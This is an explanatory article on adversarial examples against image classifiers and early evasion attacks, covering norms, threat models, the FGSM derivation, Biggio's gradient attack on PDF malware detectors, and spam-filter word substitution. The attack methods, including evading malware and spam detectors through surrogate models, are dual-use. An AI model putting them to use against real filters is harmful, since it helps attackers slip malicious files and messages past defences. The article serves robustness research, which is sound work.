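# Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision and the Attacks on Robot Policies Built on Them

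## What an image classifier computes and what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), shows a picture of a pig that a neural network labels as an airliner. A person still sees a pig, because the change to the picture, called the perturbation, is too faint to notice. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect, so an attacker computes the perturbation, usually from the network's weights.

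Researchers first described adversarial examples in deep neural networks in 2013. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for studying them. One is to defend against real attackers, who might want to get a forbidden image or a malicious file past a filter. Another is to learn how a system behaves at its worst. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. A third is to understand why networks that beat people at naming ordinary photographs could do no better than random guessing after changes that would not trouble a person.

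### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a digital photograph is a table of numbers. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, uses the example of a colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the picture contains 1.44 million numbers. Papers on adversarial examples usually divide these values by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and put them in one long list, the vector x.

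An image classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns one score for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The chain outputs the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

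The Stanford lecture works through this calculation for a picture of a cat and a classifier with three classes. The logits are 3.2 for cat, and 5.1 and −1.7 for the two wrong classes. Raising e to these powers gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13 for cat, and 0.87 and 0.00 for the wrong classes.

Training requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how bad such an answer is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the cat, the loss is −ln 0.13, or about 2.04. It would be 0 if the model gave the correct class a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if the model spread its probability evenly over ten classes.

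D2L's *Softmax Regression Implementation*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that accuracy, the share of images whose top class is correct, comes from the same logits. But accuracy changes in jumps. Making a pixel slightly brighter nearly always leaves the label unchanged, so accuracy doesn't show whether to brighten or darken the pixel. Cross-entropy loss shifts a little with almost every change, so attackers use it, as do people who train networks.

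Most of the experiments in this field use one of three collections of labelled images:

- MNIST holds small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes.
- ImageNet holds full-sized photographs, and the standard task on it has 1,000 classes.

### Two gradients from one calculation

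A gradient lists, for every number that one is free to change, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. In training, the free numbers are the weights, for which papers write θ. The training program computes the gradient with respect to θ, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. An attacker leaves the weights alone and treats the pixels as the free numbers. Belyaeva and colleagues put the two problems side by side, with J for the loss, y for the correct label, δ for the perturbation and Δ for the set of perturbations that the attacker may use:

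training: minimise J(θ, x, y) over θ

attack: maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

Backpropagation computes the gradients of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pixels. The calculation is easiest to follow in a classifier with a single layer, whose logits are Wx + b. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's error, meaning the probability the model gave the class minus the probability it should have given. For the cat image, the errors are 0.13 − 1 = −0.87 for cat, 0.87 for the leading wrong class and 0.00 for the remaining class. A weight's gradient is the error of its class times the pixel value that the weight multiplies. A pixel's gradient is the sum, over all classes, of each class's error times the weight connecting the pixel to that class. If a pixel has a weight of 0.5 towards cat and 1.5 towards the leading wrong class,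 its gradient is −0.87 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 1.5 = 0.87, so brightening it raises the loss.

In a deep network, backpropagation carries the errors backwards layer by layer and computes the weight gradients along the way. One more multiplication at the first layer gives the gradient with respect to the input, which ordinary training doesn't use. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library, obtains this gradient by adding one line of code that tells PyTorch to compute it for the image. An attacker who has the weights therefore needs only the tools used to train the network.

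### The definition, and how to measure a small change

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the broadest definition. Suppose there is an oracle O that returns the true label of any image; in practice this is a panel of people. An adversarial example for a classifier f is then any deliberately made input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ O(x′). This is hard to work with, since somebody has to consult the oracle about every candidate, and so the usual definition puts a distance in the oracle's place. Take a test image x that the classifier labels correctly as y. The image x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example within the budget ε if

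f(x′) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every entry of x′ still between 0 and 1. In a targeted attack the first condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. Papers differ on details. Carlini and colleagues note that some of them do not require a correct label at the start and accept any change of label.

The bars around δ stand for a norm, a rule that gives the size of a list of numbers. The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, whatever happens elsewhere. Here they are for an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), and three ways of altering it:

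| Perturbation δ | Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.03, −0.04) | (0.20, 0.53, 0.86) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.24, 0.54, 0.94) | 3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| (0, 0, −0.50) | (0.20, 0.50, 0.40) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A budget is meaningful only if the norm is given, because different norms can rank the same changes differently. The first two changes are equally large under L∞, even though one of them alters every pixel. The change that turns a nearly white pixel dark grey is the smallest of all under L0, but it is ten times as large as the first change under L2.

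A common budget for colour images is ε = 8/255 under L∞, which is eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A value stored as 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value stored as 3 anything from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot go below zero. Every value in the image can change by the full eight steps at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the L2 length of such a perturbation can reach about 1.74.

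### Norms as a stand-in for the eye

The definition assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes what the picture shows. Researchers would like to limit the visible difference instead, but *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) acknowledges that nobody can compute it efficiently.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says the main attraction of norms is that they are easy to compute and to reason about mathematically. The argument for L∞ in particular was that digital sensors do not register changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls that choice "reasonable but arbitrary". Carlini and colleagues defend norms on practical grounds, arguing that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too, although resisting those changes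 does not guarantee that it will resist such an attacker.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested how well pixel p-norms match human vision. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and had them use the arrow keys to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. One comparison changed 288 red values in the cat picture, all by the same amount. The median participant noticed the change at 62 steps of brightness when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Any p-norm gives the same size to two changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount, so no p-norm can account for the difference. Participants could look back at the original, which a real inspector often cannot do, but this was true for both versions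 of the change.

The norm of a change doesn't always match how different the picture looks. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that a slight rotation produces a large norm even though the picture looks the same. Conversely, Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also examined an MNIST model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within an L∞ budget of 0.4 could alter its label. When they altered digits by hand within that budget until people read them differently, the model agreed with the people in only 12% of cases, because the guarantee kept its labels fixed. However, a budget of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 steps. The assumption that changes within the budget preserve the correct label is much easier to accept at 8 steps on a colour photograph.

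LPIPS is one candidate for a better distance than the norms. It compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network, and it tracks human judgements of similarity well. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations can reverse the similarity rankings such metrics produce, so the metrics are themselves vulnerable to adversarial examples. More generally, Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, one could label any image correctly by its nearest labelled neighbour.

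### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture or tamper with the weights.

An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one. Sometimes only one kind of error matters much. The maker of a malware detector, for example, cares about malicious files that pass as harmless and much less about the reverse. Results for targeted attacks also depend on how the target class is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

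A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights and can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) places grey-box attacks between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. It considers black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers nevertheless test defences mainly in the white-box setting, because it permits the strongest attacks (*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, 2025). An older reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as a key.

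The permitted change is usually defined by a norm and a maximum size, called the budget, and is applied directly to the pixel values after training has finished. Attacks that corrupt the training data are a separate subject. An attack disproves a defence's robustness claim only if it stays within the limits stated in that claim. If the designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with a small L∞ change but exceeds 1.5 in L2 does not disprove their claim, though it may be well worth knowing about.

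### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. An image that the model gets wrong without an attack counts as an error in both.

Inkawhich's tutorial measures clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for a small MNIST network on 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy is 99.12%. Under a simple attack that takes one gradient step, accuracy falls to 87.43% at an L∞ budget of 0.1, 48.59% at 0.2 and 14.11% at 0.3. Random guessing would give about 10%. The noise is obvious at the largest budget, but a person can still read the digits.

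These figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that share exactly is infeasible for most networks, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack was too weak to find, and the percentage doesn't show how many.

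Input gradients can also be computed for a visuomotor policy, a network that maps camera images to a robot's movements. Its layers are differentiable, like a classifier's, so an attacker can define a loss on the movement, such as its distance from the correct one, and backpropagate that loss to the pixels of the camera image. Success is harder to define for a policy than for a classifier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists task failure, dangerous actions and attacker-chosen trajectories among the possible objectives, and cautions against comparing success rates across them.

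## The first gradient-based attacks, 2013

The earliest work on fooling trained classifiers dealt with spam filters, not images. Many filters of the early 2000s were linear. They gave each word a weight and blocked a message if the weights of its words added up to more than a threshold. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a keynote talk on the history of the field, gives an example with a threshold of zero. "Start" has a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each, so a message with all five words scores +6 and is blocked. The spammer then writes "st4rt" and "b4ng", which have no weight in the filter, and adds "campus", which has a weight of −4. The total falls to −1 and the message gets through.

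In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated such tricks as an optimisation problem. They assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely and looks for the smallest set of changes that gets a message past it. Their filter, which used a common linear method called naive Bayes, missed 94 of 481 spam messages before any tampering and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. They then redesigned the filter to counter this strategy, and it missed only 93, but the spammer in that test was still targeting the old filter.

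Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge. Their spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attack starts from a legitimate message and moves it towards the spam, undoing one change or replacing two changes with one wherever the result still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that it never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let the attacker use a dictionary of 23,000 words. The attack took a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes, and 10 word changes and 119,000 test messages against the other filter. These medians exclude the runs in which the attack never found a word to start from, which were 16% and 28% of the total, respectively.

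### Following the gradient of a classifier's score

An attacker who has a linear filter's weights knows which words to change. Nonlinear classifiers provide no fixed list of changes, because the effect of one feature depends on the others, and some researchers hoped this made them safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested detectors for malicious PDF files. As Biggio recounts, their attack succeeded half the time against a linear classifier. Against a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), which scores an input by comparing it with stored training examples, their strongest attack worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

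Biggio and Roli (2017) explain why this reasoning failed in *Wild Patterns*, a survey with the same main title as the talk. The attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure against other classifiers was little evidence of how stronger attacks would do. An attacker also doesn't have to invert anything, because the gradient of the score already shows which features matter for a given input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), including Šrndić and Laskov, based an attack on this idea in *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time*.

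They considered classifiers with two classes, legitimate and malicious, that compute a score g(x) and label x malicious unless the score is below zero. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max is the budget. A score just below zero would be enough to pass, but the defender could catch such a sample by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore pushes the score as low as the budget allows. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current sample and takes a step of fixed length in the opposite direction. If the step leaves the permitted region, the algorithm moves the sample back to its edge. It repeats this until the objective stops improving.

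The descent can fail when it leads away from all the training data. Training does little to constrain the score in such empty regions, so the sample may get stuck on a flat stretch where the score is still positive. An attacker working from an approximate copy of the classifier has a further problem, because the copy is least reliable there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the sample near real data:

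minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k is highest when x equals xᵢ and falls with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate samples surround x. A larger λ pulls x towards them more strongly but makes its route less direct, which may use up more of the budget.

Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3, changing its pixels by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or about 6 per pixel on average. Without the density term, the SVM reliably classified the altered image as a 7, although it barely resembled one. With the term weighted at λ = 10, the altered image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

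The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them can break the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious ones it missed. The linear SVM missed almost all of them after 5 to 10 added keywords. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack raised the count of the most useful keyword to its cap, then moved to the next. Nonlinear SVMs were somewhat harder to evade.

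Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust, partly because their gradients could be very small. Their score g passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). At a score of 0.999 this factor is about 0.001, so a step hardly changes the score and the descent soon stops. With λ = 500, the density term gave the descent a direction to follow, and the attack succeeded far more often.

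All these results assume a white-box attacker, who in Biggio and colleagues' terms has perfect knowledge. In their limited-knowledge setting, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects 100 other files, labels them with the target classifier, trains a surrogate on those labels and attacks the surrogate. Without the density term, the resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than under perfect knowledge. Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, notes that gradient descent is weaker when the attacker has to learn a surrogate, but still rates it very effective under realistic conditions.

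### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were studying what deep networks learn, not security. Earlier in the paper, they examine whether single units in a network stand for recognisable features. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label, expecting the background or the object's shape to change. The changes they found were almost invisible.

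For an image x, a perturbation r and a chosen wrong label l, the problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The requirement on the pixels is the box constraint. The label changes only in jumps, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement on it with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and c sets how heavily the perturbation's size is penalized. Suppose that an image has one pixel and that the logit for l exceeds the logit for the only other class by 4r − 1, so the label switches to l at r = 0.25. With cross-entropy as the loss and c = 1, the minimum is at r = 0.52, which is larger than necessary. With c = 2.5, it is at r = 0.12, which is too small to switch the label. A line search between these two values of c ends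 at c = 2, where r is 0.25. Because c multiplies the size of r, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the label, although Szegedy and colleagues describe the search as one for the smallest c.

For each value of c they solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. BFGS also tracks how the slope changed over earlier steps and uses this to estimate the function's curvature, which helps it choose the direction and length of the next step. A full record of the curvature needs one entry for every pair of pixel values, or about two trillion for the 800 by 600 colour picture in the Stanford lecture. L-BFGS, where the L stands for "limited-memory", avoids this by storing only the last few steps and estimating the curvature from those.

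This procedure only approximates the smallest perturbation. The loss of a neural network has many dips, so a smaller perturbation than the one found may exist. If the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, the procedure would find the smallest perturbation exactly.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. They attacked AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. In the examples they printed, which they had picked at random, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. They report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried on every network. Many of these examples also fooled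 networks with a different design or different training data.

On MNIST they recorded the average distortion that brought accuracy on the training images down to 0%:

| Classifier | Error on clean test images | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
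| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The strongest setting of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small during training, more than doubled the distortion needed to fool a classifier, but that classifier got a fifth of the clean digits wrong. The most accurate networks could be fooled with about as little distortion as the most easily fooled linear model, so high accuracy on ordinary test images gave no protection.

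Random noise had much less effect than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to 0%. The two networks with hidden layers made no errors on their training images under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the adversarial distortion that reduced their accuracy to 0%.

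### Pockets that random sampling misses

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets", which sampling around an image rarely finds but optimisation finds directly. This contradicted a common assumption that an image classifier that generalises well will give the same label to everything very close to a training image.

Sampling does so badly because random noise usually moves an image very little in the harmful direction. In an image of 784 pixels, a distortion of 0.06 has an L2 length of 28 × 0.06 = 1.68. An adversarial perturbation puts that whole length into one direction. Noise of the same strength has about the same length but spreads it over 784 perpendicular directions, so its component along any direction fixed in advance has a standard deviation of only 0.06. To move the image as far in the harmful direction as the attack does, that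 component would have to be 28 standard deviations above its mean.

But the arithmetic is the same if the network mislabels everything beyond that point rather than only a small pocket, so the failure of random noise is weak evidence that the pockets are small. A year later Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, and other colleagues argued that nearly linear behaviour in networks causes adversarial examples, an explanation that doesn't require pockets.

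Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adversarial examples might almost never turn up in a test set and still lie near virtually every image in it. The comparison can't be exact, because logits change continuously with the pixels. Any image that a network gets clearly wrong is therefore surrounded by a small region of images that it also gets wrong, and this region has volume, which the rational numbers lack. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

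They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product for all eight layers is almost 800,000. A large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, call this unpersuasive as an explanation, since such a limit describes the network as a whole and not its behaviour near a particular image. The slides suggest, more simply, that ten million training images leave big gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and that training gives a network no reason to behave smoothly inside them.

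### The question of priority

Biggio's group published first, at a European machine learning conference in 2013. Szegedy's group began circulating its paper at the end of that year and published it in 2014 at ICLR, a leading conference on neural networks. Many later papers date the subject from 2014, which Biggio and Roli call the main misconception about it. They trace the field back to the spam work of 2004 and describe the two gradient-based attacks as a "parallel discovery" from different premises. In his 2025 talk, Biggio says that Szegedy's group "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples. Severi and Oprea's university course notes, *CY 7790, Lecture 5* (2021), treat the discoveries as simultaneous.

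Biggio and Roli co-wrote the earlier paper, so they have a stake in the matter, and one detail of their account doesn't match the paper. They write that it contained the first adversarial MNIST digits against nonlinear learning algorithms, and Biggio's talk also describes the digit classifier as a nonlinear SVM. The 2013 paper specifies a linear SVM for the digits, and its evidence on nonlinear classifiers comes from the PDF files. That evidence still shows that, before Szegedy's paper was out, Biggio's group had a working gradient attack on nonlinear SVMs and small neural networks, and that the attack could succeed through a surrogate. Slides from the same course at Northeastern University list the work's limitations, including its use of only two classes and the lack of a proper evaluation on images.

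Szegedy's group attacked the best image networks of the time, chose the wrong label from many classes, and found that the necessary change was too small to see. None of this followed from the PDF results, where the altered file does not have to look the same, and it drew far more attention. The two communities knew little of each other's work. In November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* expressed the wish that someone would try the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio's group had done the year before. The paper by Szegedy's group was runner-up for ICLR's first test-of-time award in 2024, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*, and ICLR credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

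The two groups also formulated the attack differently. Szegedy's attack finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which measures how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli argue that this is the wrong test of security, because a real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget to make the error as certain as possible. In his course slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, Biggio (2022) adds that when the attacker knows the decision boundary only approximately, an example far beyond it is more likely to work than one just past it. Researchers kept both formulations. Robust accuracy at a fixed ε follows Biggio's, and average minimum distortion follows Szegedy's.

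## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

The attack by Szegedy and colleagues solves several optimisation problems for every image. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient. The method came from their view that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

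### Deriving the step

Hold the weights fixed and let g be the gradient of the loss J with respect to the n pixel values. For a small perturbation η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can pick the best value for each ηᵢ without regard to the others. That value is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

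The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients of 0.50, −0.20 and 0.01, and ε is 0.03. The perturbation is then (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the predicted rise is 0.03 × 0.71 = 0.021. The third pixel adds almost nothing, but changing it by the full amount doesn't limit how much the other two can change. Under an L2 budget, a larger change to the third pixel would leave less for the others. The best perturbation under that budget points along the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

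For a linear classifier with two classes, an FGSM step raises the loss as much as any perturbation within the budget can. Logistic regression is one such classifier. With the classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, it computes the score s = w·x + b and has the loss ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which rises whenever ys falls. The weights are the same for every input, so an FGSM step lowers ys by exactly ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the most the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

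### How small changes add up

A linear score over a 224 by 224 image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every input changes by ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 47. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.12. The two perturbations are equally large under both L∞ and L2, but the first has about 388 times the effect, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. For comparison, the two highest logits in the Stanford lecture's cat example were 1.9 apart.

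### What the attack achieved

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several kinds of classifier, including maxout networks and radial basis function (RBF) networks. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. Units in an RBF network respond only to inputs near a stored point. Confidence here is the average probability that the classifier gave to its wrong answers.

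| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST budget is large, at 64 of the 255 brightness steps. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel of a digit is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images and doesn't convert directly into brightness steps. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a gibbon after a step with ε = 0.007, the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image on the scale GoogLeNet uses. This single example doesn't show how often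 a step that small causes an error.

The attack is also cheap enough to make training networks on adversarial examples practical.

### The argument from linearity

The linear explanation starts from the limited precision of digital images, which was also the argument for the L∞ norm. A classifier's output should not change because of differences too small for an image to record. With enough pixels, a linear score can still change substantially, because the effect of an aligned perturbation grows with n while the change to each pixel stays at ε.

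The next premise is that neural networks are close to linear because people design them that way. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, consist of two linear pieces. Designers of sigmoid networks tune them to stay where the sigmoid is nearly straight. Both choices make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* records that David Choi had raised a similar idea at the Carnegie Mellon reading group a month earlier, when he asked whether the effect might be generic in very high dimensions.

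If the linear explanation is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than the isolated pockets that Szegedy's group had proposed. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit steadily along its FGSM direction and plotted the logits, which changed in nearly straight segments. The wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) give much stronger evidence against pockets in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the nearest point with a different label, then repeated the search in directions perpendicular to all those already found. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes to the image became noticeable only after about 50 directions. Linearity alone can't explain so many directions. The label given by a linear classifier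 with ten classes depends on only nine differences between weight vectors, so, leaving aside the limits on pixel values, it could have at most nine such directions, and the others require a curved boundary.

The linear explanation also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models, because models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on other models. Where both models were wrong, a softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network 54.3% of the time. Averaging over models should therefore help little, and an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples.

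Finally, if the linear explanation is right, strongly nonlinear models should resist adversarial examples. The RBF network still made many errors on them, but its confidence in those errors was close to zero, compared with an average of 60.6% on clean digits. Deeper versions were hard to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues suspected a basic conflict between making a model easy to train and making it hard to fool.

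### The boundary-tilting objection

The first objection to the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) is that both the score and the change a perturbation makes to it grow with the number of pixels, so the ratio between them can stay the same. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to make the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes.

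They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows its gradient from a "black" image turns the right half grey and then white, at which point a person would change the label too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, which also depend on what the weights respond to.

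A third objection is that the MNIST perturbations for linear models are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. The linear examples may therefore not explain the GoogLeNet ones.

In Tanay and Griffin's own account, adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes tilts towards a direction in which real images hardly vary. Suppose that images have a standard deviation of 1 in the direction that separates the classes and 0.001 in another direction. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of normally distributed images, so accuracy barely falls. But for an image one unit from the centre in the direction that separates the classes, the distance to the boundary shrinks from 0.99 to 0.16 units. An attacker can then push the image across the boundary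 with a small change, mostly in the direction in which real images hardly vary.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They measured the angle between a linear SVM's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average image. On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation they tried and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. When they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained without regularisation, the SVM did have adversarial examples, which were faint and noisy like GoogLeNet's.

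Tanay and Griffin's evidence for tilting comes from linear classifiers, and they offer the extension to deep networks only as a hypothesis. Even for linear classifiers, the usual penalty on weights stopped helping once they applied standard preprocessing to the pixels. Their follow-up, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), extends the analysis to small neural networks and argues that strong weight decay acts as a simple form of training on adversarial examples.

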